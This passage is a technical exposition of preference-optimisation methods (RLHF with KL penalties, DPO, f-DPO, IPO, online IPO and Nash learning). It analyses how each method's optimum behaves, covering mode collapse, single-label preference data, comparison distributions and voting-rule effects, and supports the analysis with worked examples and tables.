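When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, λ determines which response the policy favours. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two responses become equally likely when the difference in their rewards equals λ times the difference in their reference log-probabilities. In a simulation, one peak had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, while the other had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of about −5.95. The formula predicts a switch at λ ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy switched between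 0.15 and 0.10. By the same rule, a overtakes b in the shared example with the contradictory reference at λ = log 2/log 3, or about 0.63.

They also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across a range of penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on "1", which was more likely under the original model. The formula also favours "1", but not obviously to this extent, because equal rewards should preserve the original ratio of "1" to "2". A complete collapse therefore requires either an original ratio that was already extreme or training that overshot the optimum, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

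#### Whether the direction of the divergence is to blame

Other papers blame the reverse direction of the KL divergence, which hardly penalises a policy for omitting some responses. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that this is why training often improves a model's accuracy on one attempt but reduces the share of problems it solves in several attempts. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also blames the reverse direction and proposes a loss that approximates the forward direction within groups of sampled responses.

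GX-Chen and colleagues object that this reasoning applies only to policies that aren't flexible enough to fit their target. A single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks will cover one peak under the reverse divergence and spread over both under the forward one. A policy flexible enough to match the target exactly will do so with either divergence. If the target has only one peak, changing the divergence cannot restore the other.

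A forward KL penalty changes the target of the RLHF objective but does not prevent collapse. In the shared example at λ = 0.1, the optimum assigns a probability of about 0.93 to a, compared with 0.999 under the reverse penalty, and it still approaches the mode policy as λ falls. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore have the better argument about exact optima. Real language models are not perfectly flexible and training stops early, so the direction of the KL penalty could still matter in practice.

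Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, measured both the forward and reverse KL divergence between a model and its reference. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until just before its score on a mathematics competition began to fall, then continued training with that version as the reference. Penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A weight of 1.0 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving. As the weight increased, the reverse divergence fell sharply, while the forward divergence fell much more slowly.

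The RLHF optimum has a similar asymmetry. In the shared example, the reverse and forward divergences from the reference are 0.14 and 0.18 at λ = 1, and 0.91 and 5.4 at λ = 0.1. We would expect a large forward divergence from any policy that has reached a narrow target, so it does not show that the direction of the penalty caused the narrowing. The decline in Huang and colleagues' experiment need not have come from lost variety either, because they measured accuracy on unseen problems.

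#### How much variety models lose

Cheng and colleagues looked for the narrowing in models' reasoning. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems, sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions before and after training, and used a language model to help sort the responses by solution strategy. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a decrease of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78). About 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 samples for that question, but 16 samples could easily miss a strategy that the original model uses rarely.

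Training can widen the range of problems a model solves. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. More often in Cheng and colleagues' tests, accuracy on a single attempt rose while the share solved within 1,024 attempts fell. If a model can solve a problem only by a rare strategy, training may amplify or suppress that strategy.

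#### Changing the reward instead of the penalty

According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, maximising average reward pushes the policy towards collapse, and the KL penalty only opposes that push. The paper's remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability under the policy.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good responses that are rare under the reference, by just enough to make all good responses equally likely at the optimum. In the "1" or "2" task, many runs with this change produced the two answers about equally often. The results were less clear when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended prompts with a learned reward model. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training and 3.88 to 3.96 after two standard methods, a drop well within the standard errors of about 0.25. With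 the changed reward it was 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, but a separate measure of variety in meaning did not improve on the standard methods. The method also doesn't aim to match preferences, since it would make a and b equally likely if both counted as good, even though people prefer a by two to one.

A similar correction can make π* itself the optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* describes a reward that is positive for outputs the reference model produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often, and shows that KL-penalised training with this reward recovers the desired distribution exactly. In the shared example, the reward would be λ log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)], and the optimum would be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

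If the reward stays fixed at log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] while λ varies, the optimum becomes

π_λ ∝ (π_ref)^(1 − 1/λ) · (π*)^(1/λ).

The two weights now add up to one. As λ falls from infinity to 1, the policy moves from the reference to π* through weighted averages of their log-probabilities, which satisfies the strong criterion on that range. At λ = 1 the reference cancels out of the objective, leaving the reward and an entropy term like the one Xiao and colleagues derive differently. However, the reference keeps gibberish out of the tuned model by giving it low probability, and this correction gives extra reward to responses with low reference probability. The correction therefore depends on a reward model that scores gibberish correctly.

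## DPO when each pair carries one label

In Anthropic's public preference data, each prompt comes with two responses and a single judgement of which is better. The measured preference probability is then 1 for every pair, even where many people would have disagreed with the rater. DPO has no optimum on such a pair, so the formula for its optimum no longer applies. The loss keeps falling as the losing response's probability approaches zero, whatever the reference model and the value of λ.

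### Why the loss has no minimum

In their 2024 paper, Hu and colleagues rearrange the DPO loss for a single comparison. Apart from a constant, it equals

log(γ + v), with γ = [π_ref(y_l)/π_ref(y_w)]^λ and v = [π(y_l)/π(y_w)]^λ.

The reference appears only in γ, and training changes only v. Because log(γ + v) increases with v, its minimum is at v = 0, where the loser has no probability and the winner has some. Changing λ or the reference changes the shape of the curve but doesn't move the minimum. With the constant restored, the loss is log(1 + v/γ), which approaches zero as v does but stays positive while the loser has any probability.

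In the shared example, the reference gives a and b equal probability, so γ is 1 at every λ. Suppose one rater preferred a to b. The table shows the odds of a over b when the loss on that pair falls to 0.1 and to 0.01.

| λ | Odds of a over b at loss 0.1 | Odds at loss 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 billion | about 10²⁰ |
| 0.5 | 90 | 9,900 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 99 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.05 |

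In every row, the odds go to infinity if training continues indefinitely. λ therefore doesn't change the limit, but it greatly affects how far the policy has moved by the time the loss is small.

Single labels cause this failure only when the responses to a prompt can be split into two groups, with at least one comparison between them, so that one group wins every such comparison. Raising the winning group's odds then always lowers the loss, however high those odds already are. Such a split always exists for a prompt with one labelled pair, but not for three responses whose labels form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), so DPO stays at the reference in that case.

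Driving the loser's probability to zero also leaves open how the policy splits the remaining probability among the other responses. If the only label in the shared example is a over b, every policy of the form (p, 0, 1 − p) with p above zero has the same limiting loss. One of them is (0.01, 0, 0.99), which nearly always gives c, the worst response. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) pointed out early on that without enough constraints, the DPO optimum is undefined and the KL regularisation fails.

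When each response has its own parameter, gradient training raises the winner, a, and lowers the loser, b, so the probability ends up on a. The outcome can differ when responses share tokens. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses a bag-of-words model, in which a response's probability depends only on how often each token occurs. In that model, DPO shifts probability away from the winner and towards sequences made up of the tokens that most distinguish the winner from the loser.

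For example, take a vocabulary of four equally likely words and a label that favours "tea is nice" over "tea is awful". Training raises the score of "nice" and lowers that of "awful" by the same amount. Once those scores reach 5 and −5, "tea is nice" is 22,000 times as likely as "tea is awful". But its probability has dropped from 1.6% to 0.004%, while that of "nice nice nice" has risen to 96%.

### The same argument for f-DPO

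f-DPO generalises DPO by replacing the reverse KL penalty with another f-divergence, a measure of the form Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)) with f convex. Its loss uses the derivative f′ where DPO uses a logarithm:

−log σ( λ f′[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − λ f′[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ).

When f(t) = t log t, f′(t) is log t + 1, the ones cancel, and the loss is DPO's. In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Hu and colleagues note that a valid f-DPO loss needs an f′ that is invertible and undefined at zero. They conclude from this and the convexity of f that f′(t) goes to −∞ as t goes to zero, as it does for the usual choices. If the winner's probability is held at any positive value while the loser's goes to zero, the loser's f′ term goes to −∞, so the expression inside σ goes to +∞ and the loss goes to zero. No step depends on the reference or on λ, so, in their words, "no interpolation occurs at all".

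Only the loser can produce this effect. The winner's ratio to the reference cannot exceed 1/π_ref(y_w), so its term has a ceiling.

The choice of divergence still affects a finite training run. For the forward KL divergence, f′(t) is −1/t, which falls much faster than a logarithm as t approaches zero. With two responses, an even reference and λ = 0.1, the forward version reaches a loss of 0.01 when the loser still has a probability of about 1%. DPO reaches the same loss only when the loser's probability is about 10⁻²⁰.

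### Bandit experiments

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified the problem with deterministic preferences and proposed another loss, IPO, to avoid it. They pointed out that the KL penalty weakens gradually as preferences approach certainty. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, keeping the preferred response at 60% requires a λ of 1.7 when two thirds of people prefer it, 11 when 99% do and 23 when 99.99% do. When everyone prefers it, no λ is high enough.

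In the simplest case, there are two responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and people always prefer the same one. DPO gives the preferred response all the probability at every λ. IPO, whose loss is minimized at a finite gap between the responses' log-probabilities, gives it σ(0.5/λ), which is 51% at λ = 10, 62% at λ = 1 and 99% at λ = 0.1.

They then trained policies on sampled labels. These were bandit problems, in which the policy chose among fixed responses without a prompt. The first dataset had three responses and one label per pair: a over b, b over c and a over c. The policy was a softmax of three numbers, and each run took 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.01. They repeated every setting with ten random seeds and found almost no variation. DPO converged to always choosing response a at every λ they tried. IPO kept a mixture of responses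 when λ was high.

Azar and colleagues conclude that DPO ends at a single response however strong the regularisation. This is true in the limit, but a training run may not reach it. Late in plain gradient descent, each further tenfold rise in the odds multiplies the training needed by about 10^λ, which is 10 at λ = 1 and 100,000 at λ = 5. Adam offsets part of this slowdown, but a run at a very high λ would probably still stop near the reference.

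A second experiment looked at a response, c, that never wins. DPO drove its probability to zero at every λ, whereas IPO lowered it gradually as λ fell. Azar and colleagues consider this less damaging than collapse onto one response but much more common, because when the set of possible responses is huge, a small dataset will include many that appear once or twice and never win. However, the printed dataset contains only two comparisons, one won by a over b and one by b over a. The DPO loss on that dataset would not involve c, so training would leave c's score unchanged. The reported result fits a dataset in which c lost at least once, so the printed dataset is probably a mistake.

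A third experiment used known preference probabilities for four responses, with a uniform reference. The fourth response beat each of the others 75% of the time. The first beat the second 99% of the time but won 25% of its comparisons with the third and fourth. At λ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response, while DPO favoured the first. Azar and colleagues attribute this difference to the first response's 99% win rate over the second.

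This last result is hard to reconcile with DPO's exact optimum. If all pairs occur equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by their total win rates, and the fourth response's total of 2.25 out of 3 is far above the first's 1.49. DPO should then favour the fourth response as well. Uneven sampling of the pairs is one possible explanation.

### How an imperfect reward model protects RLHF

A reward model fitted to single labels has the same problem in principle, because the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. Azar and colleagues observe that in practice the reward model underfits such labels, partly because developers regularise it, so its scores stay finite. The second stage of RLHF then has a finite optimum. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability and the reward gap is 3, the optimal policy gives the winner 95% at λ = 1 and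 57% at λ = 10. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. The explanation is plausible, but none of their experiments includes a reward model.

DPO can get similar protection from early stopping. If training stops when the loss on a pair is 0.1, λ times the shift in log-odds is 2.25, which is also the score gap at which a reward model has a loss of 0.1. RLHF with that reward model would give the same odds between the two responses.

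An RLHF developer can train the reward model once and then choose λ, but in DPO, λ also determines how quickly training reaches a given loss. The same DPO training schedule therefore ends at different gaps for different values of λ.

### Why trained models still resemble the reference

Besides early stopping, weight decay and limited capacity, Hu and colleagues list dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and machine precision among the constraints that keep real training from reaching the limit. Their DPO run on Anthropic's data made one pass through the dataset with a learning rate of one millionth, which limits how far the policy can move from the reference, where it starts. When λ is high, the gradient also shrinks after a small shift, as the table of odds suggests, so λ can appear to work as intended.

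A network with limited capacity can recover the disagreement that single labels hide, because it pools labels from similar prompts. Suppose a network cannot tell 100 prompts apart, and 70 of their labels favour one kind of answer while 30 favour the other. For this network, the preference probability is 0.7 and the optimum is finite. How much real networks pool labels depends on their size and how long they train, and a large enough network could memorise every label.

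Weight decay also makes the optimum finite, but it pulls parameters towards zero rather than towards their values in the reference model. In a softmax with one number per response, zero parameters mean a uniform policy. With two responses, one label and a fixed amount of weight decay, the policy approaches an even split as λ falls to zero, because the preference term becomes too weak to offset the decay. As λ rises, the policy approaches the reference if the reference already favours the winner, and an even split if it does not. Weight decay therefore restores some of the reference's influence, but DPO still meets neither interpolation criterion.

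Early stopping is hard to tune. The same stopping point applies to every pair, and *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* warns that stopping early enough to avoid degenerate solutions on near-identical responses may underfit pairs whose responses differ more. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) adds that the loss on held-out comparisons is an unreliable guide to when to stop, because it only loosely tracks the quality of the model's responses.

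### How constraints separate DPO from RLHF

The derivation linking DPO to RLHF assumes that training can reach any policy, so the constraints that keep DPO usable also weaken that link. Kong and colleagues argue that constraints can obscure the link. An earlier workshop version, *Unavoidable Learning Constraints Alter the Foundations of Direct Preference Optimization*, holds that the derivation no longer applies. The theorem in Hu and colleagues' 2024 paper supports the milder claim, since it proves only that the constrained optima of DPO and RLHF can differ.

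The proof uses a simple case in which every prompt has two responses, the reference gives each a probability of one half, λ is 1 and raters sometimes disagree. RLHF with the true scores then minimises KL(π‖π*), while DPO minimises KL(π*‖π). Both divergences are zero at π*, so the two methods have the same optimum when the policy is unconstrained. If the policy cannot reach π*, the direction of the divergence affects which of the available policies is best.

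DPO and RLHF can give very different results even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Suppose the model must give the first response the same probability on two equally common prompts, although π* gives it 0.99 on one and 0.5 on the other. DPO averages the probabilities, which gives about 0.75, while RLHF averages the log-odds, which gives about 0.91.

Hu and colleagues also ran a test on the shared example, with λ at 0.1 and 100 passes through the data. They added the same penalty, α times the sum of the squared probabilities, to both losses as a stand-in for weight decay. The two trained policies were almost identical when α was zero and moved considerably further apart as α increased. The preference probabilities in this test were strictly between 0 and 1, so the separation does not depend on each pair having a single label.

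In their rederivation of DPO, which the 2024 paper sets out, Kong and colleagues apply the same function to the policy's odds and the reference's odds, then treat the results as two draws from a zero-mean Gaussian with a shared, unknown variance. Estimating that variance separately for each comparison gives exactly log(γ + v). Hu and colleagues admit that nobody believes preference labels are Gaussian. They aim to show that how a loss behaves under real training conditions matters more than the rationale behind it.

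In this reading, γ acts as a noise level. When the reference favours the loser, γ is large and the curve is nearly straight, so the gradient with respect to v barely changes as v falls. When γ is small, the curve is steepest near zero. The reference therefore affects where constrained training stops, but not where the loss is lowest.

### Changing the labels

A more direct remedy is to replace the label of 1 with a soft label, a number q strictly between 0 and 1. The loss is then smallest at a finite value, u = log [q/(1 − q)], as it is when annotators disagree. Here u is again the expression inside σ when the labelled winner comes first. If q is the true share of raters who prefer the labelled winner, DPO again meets only the weak interpolation criterion.

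With one label per pair, the true share of people who prefer the labeled winner is unknown. Label smoothing assumes the same share for every pair, such as 0.9. Alternatively, adding one imaginary vote to each side gives an estimate of 2/3 from a single label and 11/12 from ten unanimous labels. The table shows the winner's probability at DPO's optimum when 80% of people agree with the label and the reference model gives both responses equal probability.

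| Value used for the pair | Winner's probability at λ = 5 | At λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label, 1 | 100% | 100% |
| True share, 0.8 | 57% | 80% |
| Smoothed label, 0.9 | 61% | 90% |
| One added vote per side, 0.667 | 53% | 67% |

Smoothing the labels to any value below 1 restores the influence of λ and the reference. The smoothed value doesn't depend on the size of the majority, so a 51 to 49 split and a 99 to 1 split get the same label. In the shared example, smoothing the labels a over b, b over c and a over c to 0.9 gives an optimum of about (0.82, 0.16, 0.02) at λ = 1, while the true shares give (0.63, 0.32, 0.05).

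Several annotators per pair would measure the shares directly, but a few annotators are often not enough. Gopalan and colleagues model the number of wins for a pair as a binomial count, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Under that model, when the true share is 0.8, three raters are unanimous 52% of the time and ten raters are unanimous 11% of the time. If a prompt's only labelled pair gets a unanimous verdict, DPO still has no finite optimum for that prompt unless the developer smooths the labels or adds votes.

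A penalty can have the same effect as changing the labels. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) penalises the divergence between an even split and the policy's implied preference for a pair, measured relative to the reference. Up to a constant, this is the same as adding votes split evenly between the two responses, which pull the policy's ratio of their probabilities towards the reference's. The paper proves that an optimum exists once the penalty is strong enough. At that threshold strength, the loss has the same gradient as one computed on altered preference data.

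### Remedies for over-optimisation

Other recent work changes the loss or the policy, but not the labels, to address *over-optimisation*, in which the training loss keeps improving while the model's responses get no better or even get worse. Not all of these remedies restore the reference model's influence.

*C2-DPO* (2025) treats DPO as a classification problem and finds it underspecified, so the probabilities of both the winning and losing responses can collapse. It adds constraints on how probability moves between the two, to address the winning response's loss of probability. Soft labels alone may not prevent that loss, because they fix only the ratio between the two probabilities.

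Barla and colleagues blame over-optimisation on treating uncertain reward estimates as if they were exact. Their method, PEPO, trains several DPO-style models on separate parts of the data. It then bases each response's probability on the lowest value any of the models assigns, adjusted for scale, so a response gets a high probability only if every model rates it highly. PEPO improved on DPO with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and also performed well with a 34-billion-parameter model.

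PEPO also adds a positive number s inside the logistic function, so the loss on a pair is −log σ(u + s). This shift makes the model's estimates more cautious, but it does not make the optimum finite, because the loss keeps falling as u grows. Barla and colleagues make the optimum finite in their analysis by allowing only policies for which u lies within a fixed bound of 2R, where R is the largest possible reward. On a pair with one label, training pushes u up to that bound, and the winner's odds are the reference's odds multiplied by exp(2R/λ). That factor approaches 1 as λ rises and grows without limit as λ falls, so the bound restores both limits of the weak criterion for the pair.

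## IPO and average win rates

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) keeps the KL penalty of RLHF but replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with a response's average probability of being preferred to another response drawn from a fixed comparison distribution. This probability is at most 1, so even when labels are unanimous, the reward stays finite and the KL penalty keeps its effect.

### The reward and its optimum

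Let μ be the distribution that supplies the responses people compare, usually the reference policy. The average win rate of a response is

g(y) = Σ μ(y′) p*(y ≻ y′),

where a response beats a copy of itself half the time. IPO maximises Σ π(y) g(y) − λ KL(π‖π_ref). This is the RLHF objective with a different reward, so the optimum has the same form:

π_λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/λ).

Azar and colleagues place IPO and DPO in one family of objectives, each of which averages some function of the win probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, averaging the log-odds of winning, log [p*/(1 − p*)], gives r*(y) minus a constant, so the optimum is the same as DPO's. Log-odds magnify differences near certainty, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, and a rise to 100% counts infinitely. IPO averages the probabilities unchanged, which is why its name includes "identity".

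### From win rates to a squared loss

Let h(y, y′) be log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] − log [π(y′)/π_ref(y′)], the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds of y over y′. At the optimum, h(y, y′) = [g(y) − g(y′)]/λ for every pair. A squared loss could enforce this equality if g were known.

Azar and colleagues prove that individual labels can replace g. The resulting loss to minimise is the average of (h(y, y′) − I/λ)², where I is 1 if the rater prefers y to y′ and 0 otherwise. Although the average of I for any one pair is p*(y ≻ y′) and not a difference in win rates, the replacement works because h is a difference between two terms, each of which involves only one response. Across the dataset, each response's term is fitted to the labels from all of that response's comparisons, and those labels average to g. The proof requires both responses to be drawn independently from μ.

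Each comparison enters the loss twice, once with the winner first (I = 1) and once with the loser first (I = 0). Swapping the order only changes the sign of h, so with the winner first the two terms average to

½[(h − 1/λ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2λ))² + a constant.

The IPO loss for a winner y_w and a loser y_l is therefore

( log [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2λ) )².

### One label per pair

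Suppose there are only two responses and a share p of raters prefer y₁. In IPO, the target for h is 1/(2λ) for a share p of the labels and −1/(2λ) for the rest. The loss is smallest when h equals the average target, (p − ½)/λ. For DPO, the corresponding shift is log [p/(1 − p)]/λ. The table gives both shifts multiplied by λ.

| Share preferring y₁ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
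| 75% | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 |

A pair labeled only once falls in the last row, so IPO multiplies the reference's odds for the winner by exp(0.5/λ), which is finite. A winner that starts at 50% rises to 62% at λ = 1 and to 99% at λ = 0.1, while one that starts at 10% rises to 15% and 94%, so the result depends on both the reference and λ.

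Because its scale is bounded, IPO hardly distinguishes a 90% majority from a unanimous one. With an even reference, DPO at λ = 1 reproduces every two-way split exactly, but no single λ does this for IPO across all prompts, since it requires a λ of about 0.25 for a 60/40 split, 0.18 for 90/10 and 0.11 for 99/1.

As with DPO, one labelled pair does not determine the probabilities of the other responses. Azar and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique when μ covers exactly the responses that the reference can give, and show that it may not be unique otherwise. If the only label in the shared example is a over b, then at λ = 1 every policy under which a is 1.65 times as likely as b has zero loss, including one that gives c, the worst response, 97% of the time.

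### The three-response example

With comparisons drawn from the reference, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the average win rate of a is

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.667 + 0.2 × 0.857 ≈ 0.638.

The same calculation gives 0.483 for b and 0.257 for c. The optimum then varies with λ as follows.

| λ | Optimal policy (a, b, c) | Distance to π_ref | Distance to π* | Distance to mode policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.45, 0.39, 0.16) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
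| 0.5 | (0.51, 0.37, 0.12) | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.26 | (0.60, 0.33, 0.07) | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | (0.82, 0.17, 0.01) | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.03 | (0.99, 0.01, 0.00) | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

IPO follows almost the same path as DPO. IPO passes closest to π* at λ ≈ 0.26 and DPO at λ ≈ 1.18, and at those points their policies are the same to two decimal places. The values of λ differ because the logistic function has a slope of at most one quarter, so gaps between win rates are at most a quarter as large as gaps between scores. The two losses therefore have different strengths of regularisation when compared at equal λ.

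Because win rates are always finite, both limits follow as they did for DPO, with the highest win rate in place of the highest score. Hu and colleagues prove that IPO meets the weak criterion without the assumption they need for DPO, that raters disagree at least occasionally about every pair. IPO still fails the strong criterion because one of its limits is a single response.

In the paper's test with λ = 0.00001, which makes the target 1/(2λ) equal to 50,000, IPO put all its probability on *a*. The paper warns that targets this large can destabilise training.

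### How the comparison distribution can change the winner

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the choice of μ affects the size of the gaps between average win rates but not their order. If a has a higher score than b, a is more likely than b to beat any given opponent, so a has the higher average win rate however the opponents are weighted. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a broader class of preferences, in which a response's advantage never shrinks as the opponent moves further down the ranking.

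Outside that class, the winner can change. Suppose 50% of people rank three responses a > b > c, 5% rank them a > c > b, and 45% rank them b > c > a. Then 55% prefer a to b, 55% prefer a to c, and 95% prefer b to c. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to a over b and b over c would require 96% to prefer a to c, so no scores fit all three pairs.

| Comparison distribution μ (a, b, c) | g(a) | g(b) | g(c) | Limit as λ → 0 |
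|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.48, 0.48, 0.04) | 0.526 | 0.494 | 0.260 | a |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.530 | 0.570 | 0.300 | b |
| Uniform | 0.533 | 0.633 | 0.333 | b |

The winner switches from a to b once c makes up more than a ninth of the comparisons, even though nobody's preferences have changed and c never wins. This example adapts a construction by Chen, He and colleagues, who also prove that for every fixed μ there are preferences under which a response that beats all the others by majority does not get the highest probability. For some consistent majority rankings, no choice of μ makes IPO reproduce the whole order.

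Under uniform comparisons, the average win rate is the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate credit for every rival a voter ranks below it. In the example, 55% of people rank *a* first, but 45% rank it last. Only 5% rank *b* last, so *b* wins as the compromise. Whether that is a flaw depends on the purpose, but a developer who uses IPO adopts a voting rule whose result depends on how often weak candidates appear.

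DPO involves the same rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that scores fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss under uniform comparisons rank responses by Borda count, even when the model is wrong. The argument extends to any μ. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

Σ μ(y′) σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = g(y),

and the left side rises with r(y), so the fitted scores and the win rates have the same order. When the fitted scores are finite, DPO and IPO therefore end at the same response as λ falls to zero.

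Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences under such a rule. Suppose slightly more than 30% of people, all from the group that ranks a above b and b above c, claimed to prefer c to b. Under uniform comparisons, b's win rate would fall below that of a, so their favourite would win.

Weak opponents also shrink the gaps in win rate between good responses. Suppose one good response is preferred to another by two to one, and 98% of comparisons are against gibberish that both always beat. Their win rates then differ by 0.003, compared with 0.167 if the only opponents were these two responses. At λ = 0.1, IPO multiplies the odds of the better one by 1.03 in the first case and by 5.3 in the second. A uniform μ over all possible strings would be nearly all gibberish, so drawing comparisons from the reference matters a great deal. DPO does not have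 this problem when the Bradley–Terry model holds, because Bradley–Terry scores do not depend on μ.

### Drawing comparisons from the current policy

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, remove the fixed comparison distribution. In online IPO, the policy in training generates both responses, and a trained preference model labels them. Training can stop only at a policy that satisfies

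π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p*(y ≻ π)/λ),

where p*(y ≻ π) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π itself.

This condition also describes the solution to a game that *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) had proposed. Two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability of giving the preferred response, minus λ times the player's own KL divergence from the reference, plus λ times the opponent's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. Munos and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium for every positive λ. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, an older game theory concept in which players choose better actions more often, but not always.

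To find the limit as λ falls to zero, let ν be any equilibrium of the unpenalised game. The penalised equilibrium π_λ does at least as well as ν in the penalised game, and ν does at least as well as π_λ in the unpenalised game. Combining these inequalities gives KL(π_λ‖π_ref) ≤ KL(ν‖π_ref). The policy therefore converges to the unpenalised equilibrium closest to the reference in KL divergence.

Liu and colleagues prove that if one response beats every other by majority and there are no ties, the only equilibrium without the penalty is to always give that response. In the electorate above, online IPO therefore approaches always giving a as λ falls to 0, even with the reference (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), for which ordinary IPO approaches always giving b. This happens because c disappears from the policy and no longer raises the win rate of b. Response a becomes more likely than b only when λ falls below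 about 0.36, and its probability reaches 99% when λ is about 0.01. Under the Bradley–Terry model the limit is again the mode policy, so online IPO also meets the weak criterion and fails the strong one.

Cyclic preferences give a different result. If each of three responses beats the next with two thirds of the vote, the equilibrium tends to one third each. Ordinary IPO with comparisons drawn from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) instead tends to put all probability on a, because the response that a beats is common in that distribution. Liu and colleagues also show that the unpenalised equilibrium uses only responses from the Smith set, so online IPO satisfies the weak criterion when that set replaces the mode.

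Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium represents diverse opinions better than reward maximisation does. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that form a cycle. When one group is one percentage point smaller than a third, the equilibrium gives the three responses with probabilities of about 0.338, 0.338 and 0.323, while reward maximisation always gives the first response. But the variety comes from the cycle. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives that response, as the mode policy does, so the policy's proportions need not match the proportions of opinion.

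#### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Calandriello and colleagues show that the average gradient of online IPO matches that of self-play, in which a policy improves against a copy of itself. Self-play can circle an equilibrium without converging to it. Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, in which the opponent mixes the current policy with the reference. They prove that after T steps the KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(λ²(T + 1)). Under this bound, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps at λ = 0.1 and 8 million at λ = 0.01. The guarantee therefore weakens as λ approaches zero, the limit that matters here, though actual training may need far fewer steps.

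Chen, He and colleagues study a coarser procedure that trains IPO to its optimum, collects new comparisons from the resulting policy and trains again. In the three-way cycle with a fixed, uniform reference, their condition implies that the policy oscillates when λ is below about 0.096. If the developer also replaces the reference with the latest policy each round, the shifts accumulate, so with unchanged comparisons, ten rounds at λ = 1 give the same policy as one round at λ = 0.1. Under Bradley–Terry preferences with distinct scores, repeating these rounds moves the policy to the highest-scoring response at any λ.

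They simulated these dynamics on preferences built from NVIDIA's HelpSteer ratings, where 118 cases were cyclic and 4,924 had a strong, consistent order. Relying more on the current policy increased oscillation in the cyclic cases and concentration in the ordered ones. The cycles are partly artificial because the simulation compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality, such as an aspect of helpfulness.

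Calandriello and colleagues tested online IPO on summarisation with a 770-million-parameter model. With λ tuned separately for each method, PaLM 2, another language model, rated online IPO's summaries above online DPO's 61% of the time. The two methods performed similarly at low λ, but IPO's score fell much faster as λ rose. Calandriello and colleagues attribute this to IPO's stronger regularisation, which the smaller gaps between win rates would produce at equal λ.

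## A proof that covers the whole DPO family

DPO and IPO both fail the strong criterion, and so does every other loss of the same general form. Hu and colleagues prove this for a family they call quasi-convex preference optimisation (QPO). They also prove that, under some conditions, no loss in the family can bring the policy closer to π* on bad prompts while preserving it on good ones.

### What belongs to the family

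For a comparison with winner y_w and loser y_l, let

u = μ[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − μ[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)],

where μ is any increasing function. A loss belongs to the family if it averages some function ψ(u, λ) over the comparisons, and ψ is differentiable and quasi-convex in u. A quasi-convex curve has at most one valley, so once it starts to rise it never falls again. A curve that falls forever also qualifies. The policy affects the loss only through u, which is zero whenever the policy equals the reference.

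DPO sets μ to the logarithm and ψ to −log σ(λu). IPO also uses the logarithm, with ψ = (u − 1/(2λ))². f-DPO keeps DPO's ψ but replaces the logarithm with f′, which is increasing because f is convex.

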